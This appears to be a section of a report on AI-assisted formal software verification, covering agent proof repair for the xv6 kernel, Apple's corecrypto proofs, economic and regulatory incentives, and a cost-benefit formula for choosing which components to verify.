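Each time the xv6 team changed the kernel's source and recompiled it, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours. The team also had agents build tools that reduced this work, for example by referring to functions by name instead of by numerical address. People would probably never have been willing to repair machine-code proofs after every recompilation.

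If Linux were divided into 4,500 pieces the size of xv6, and an agent took four hours to repair the proof of each, updating the whole proof would take 18,000 agent hours and cost about $200,000 at $11 an hour. That cost might be acceptable for a major release, but not for each of the thousands of changes that go into one.

Changes to specifications take longer, because many proofs may depend on a single specification. The xv6 team often strengthened a specification, tried the proof again and found another gap, and each round took about an hour. Agents could write new proofs with little supervision but needed careful guidance to revise old ones. One agent spent two days failing to adapt some proofs to a more realistic model of memory. After two other agents reviewed its plan about ten times, it finished the work in two hours.

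A new version of the proving tool can also break the proof of a correct, unchanged program. In Dafny or Verus, for example, a new version of the solver may search in a different order and run out of time. In Lean or Rocq, updates to libraries and tactics can break proofs. A team can avoid this by keeping the old versions, but it then misses fixes such as those for the Lean kernel bugs of 2026.

Apple designed its method with such changes in mind. Its cryptographic library, corecrypto, runs on more than 2.5 billion active devices, so the company is cautious about adding code to it. But it also improves the code regularly and wanted to keep the proofs valid with as little effort as possible. The method has these steps:

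1. Engineers write a model of the C code in Cryptol, a language for describing cryptographic algorithms, and a tool called SAW checks that the two match.
2. A program translates the Cryptol model into Isabelle.
3. Engineers translate the published standard into Isabelle by hand.
4. They prove in Isabelle that the model and the standard are equivalent.
5. For parts written in assembly for speed, they prove that each routine does the same as the C routine it replaces.

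If engineers later write a faster assembly routine, they can keep the proof about the standard and compare the new routine only with its C version. The first four stages still took more than 50,000 proof steps, and Apple had to build a large library of reusable lemmas. Apple assumes that the compiler works correctly, and it could not verify ML-DSA for every message length because of a limitation in SAW.

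Apple added quantum-secure encryption to corecrypto in 2024 and published these proofs in May 2026. The proofs uncovered a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA that could have produced wrong output in rare cases. Apple fixed the error before the code reached any product.

Many companies update their software several times a day. They could release each version after ordinary tests and finish the proof later, but users would run unverified code in the meantime. That might be acceptable for a change to a menu but too risky for a change to encryption. An urgent security fix is risky either way, because users remain exposed to the original flaw while they wait for the proof. Before release, a team could at least prove that the code has no memory errors, and leave the more demanding proofs for later.

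### Why anyone would pay for it

AI-driven attacks are the most immediate incentive to adopt verified software. Anthropic had its models try to turn vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. Mozilla had already fixed these vulnerabilities, but attackers can use the same ability on computers that have not received an update.

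Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that, for this reason, the standard defences are no longer enough. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* makes a related case for proving that vulnerabilities are absent instead of racing to fix them one at a time. The argument is strongest for memory errors, since one specification rules out a large class of attacks, and weaker for logic bugs, where someone must first know the rule the code should follow. Both companies have a commercial interest in AI-assisted verification.

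AI-written code is another incentive to verify software, because a company that generates code faster than its staff can read it needs some other reason to trust it. Participants in the 2026 round tables observed that developers increasingly accept generated code with little scrutiny. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and would then prefer that code to handwritten code.

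These benefits often go to users, while the developer pays for the proof. Some regulations and purchasing rules give developers a direct financial reason to write proofs. The highest assurance level of Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating secure products, requires formal methods in the design. In aviation, the DO-333 standard lets manufacturers use formal analysis in place of some tests. So far, such rules affect only specialised markets. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive is broader, because it treats software as a product whose maker can be liable for damage from defects. It does not require formal proofs, and nobody yet knows how much weight courts will give them.

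Governments can also pay for the work directly. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded a programme in the 2010s that put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter. It has since started another to translate old C code into Rust automatically. Public money is particularly useful for processor models, libraries and open-source components, which many companies use but no single company has enough reason to verify.

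New firms are betting that private customers will pay as well. &Truth, co-founded by the Stanford professor Clark Barrett, competes with Axiom, Logical Intelligence and large AI companies. According to Metz, these companies hope to verify software in hours or days. Their success will depend partly on whether customers can tell a strong guarantee from a weak one, because if products were labeled only "verified," the company that proved the least would have an advantage.

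### Whether to verify only critical components

Tom's Hardware calls verifying all the software on Earth a questionable use of resources, but welcomes the ability to verify critical code such as Signal's. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines and planning in advance for people to adopt the verified versions. It recommends adding other defences for larger programs and for faster results.

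A small verified component can protect a computer from unverified programs. The xv6 team added a sandbox, which stops a program from opening files or ending other processes. They proved that, whatever code the program contains, the kernel remains safe and the program can change only files it already has open. A company could confine a large application this way without proving anything about the application itself.

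Methods that don't require a formal proof may also find more bugs for the same money. Help Net Security reports that code review by Claude found a flaw in Caliptra, a security component for chips, that could have let a chip run unverified firmware, and another in macOS that could let a local user take ownership of certain files.

Isolation limits the damage a program can do but does not make the program correct. A banking application in a sandbox can still send money to the wrong account. Even the xv6 sandbox lets a program print anything, including a prompt that looks as if it came from the system, so the team's theorem guarantees nothing about the screen output until the next restart.

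Critical components can also be hard to identify. An image decoder or an XML parser looks unimportant, but an attacker can use it to enter a system that handles passwords or payments. The 123 libraries that Anthropic and Theorem worked on include many such components.

Cheaper proofs also change which components are worth verifying. If a proof reduces the chance of a failure by p, the failure would cost L, and the proof and its maintenance cost C, then verification pays when

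p · L > C.

If the failure of a 10,000-line component would cost $10 million, verifying it at seL4's 2009 cost of $362 a line would cost $3.6 million, and would have to reduce the chance of failure by 36 percentage points to break even. At the estimated model cost for xv6, about $3.60 a line, a reduction of 0.36 points would be enough. The real difference is smaller, because the seL4 figure includes salaries and the writing of the kernel, while the xv6 figure covers only the use of Claude. But even at ten times the xv6 figure, many components that nobody considers critical would be worth verifying, at least against crashes and memory errors.
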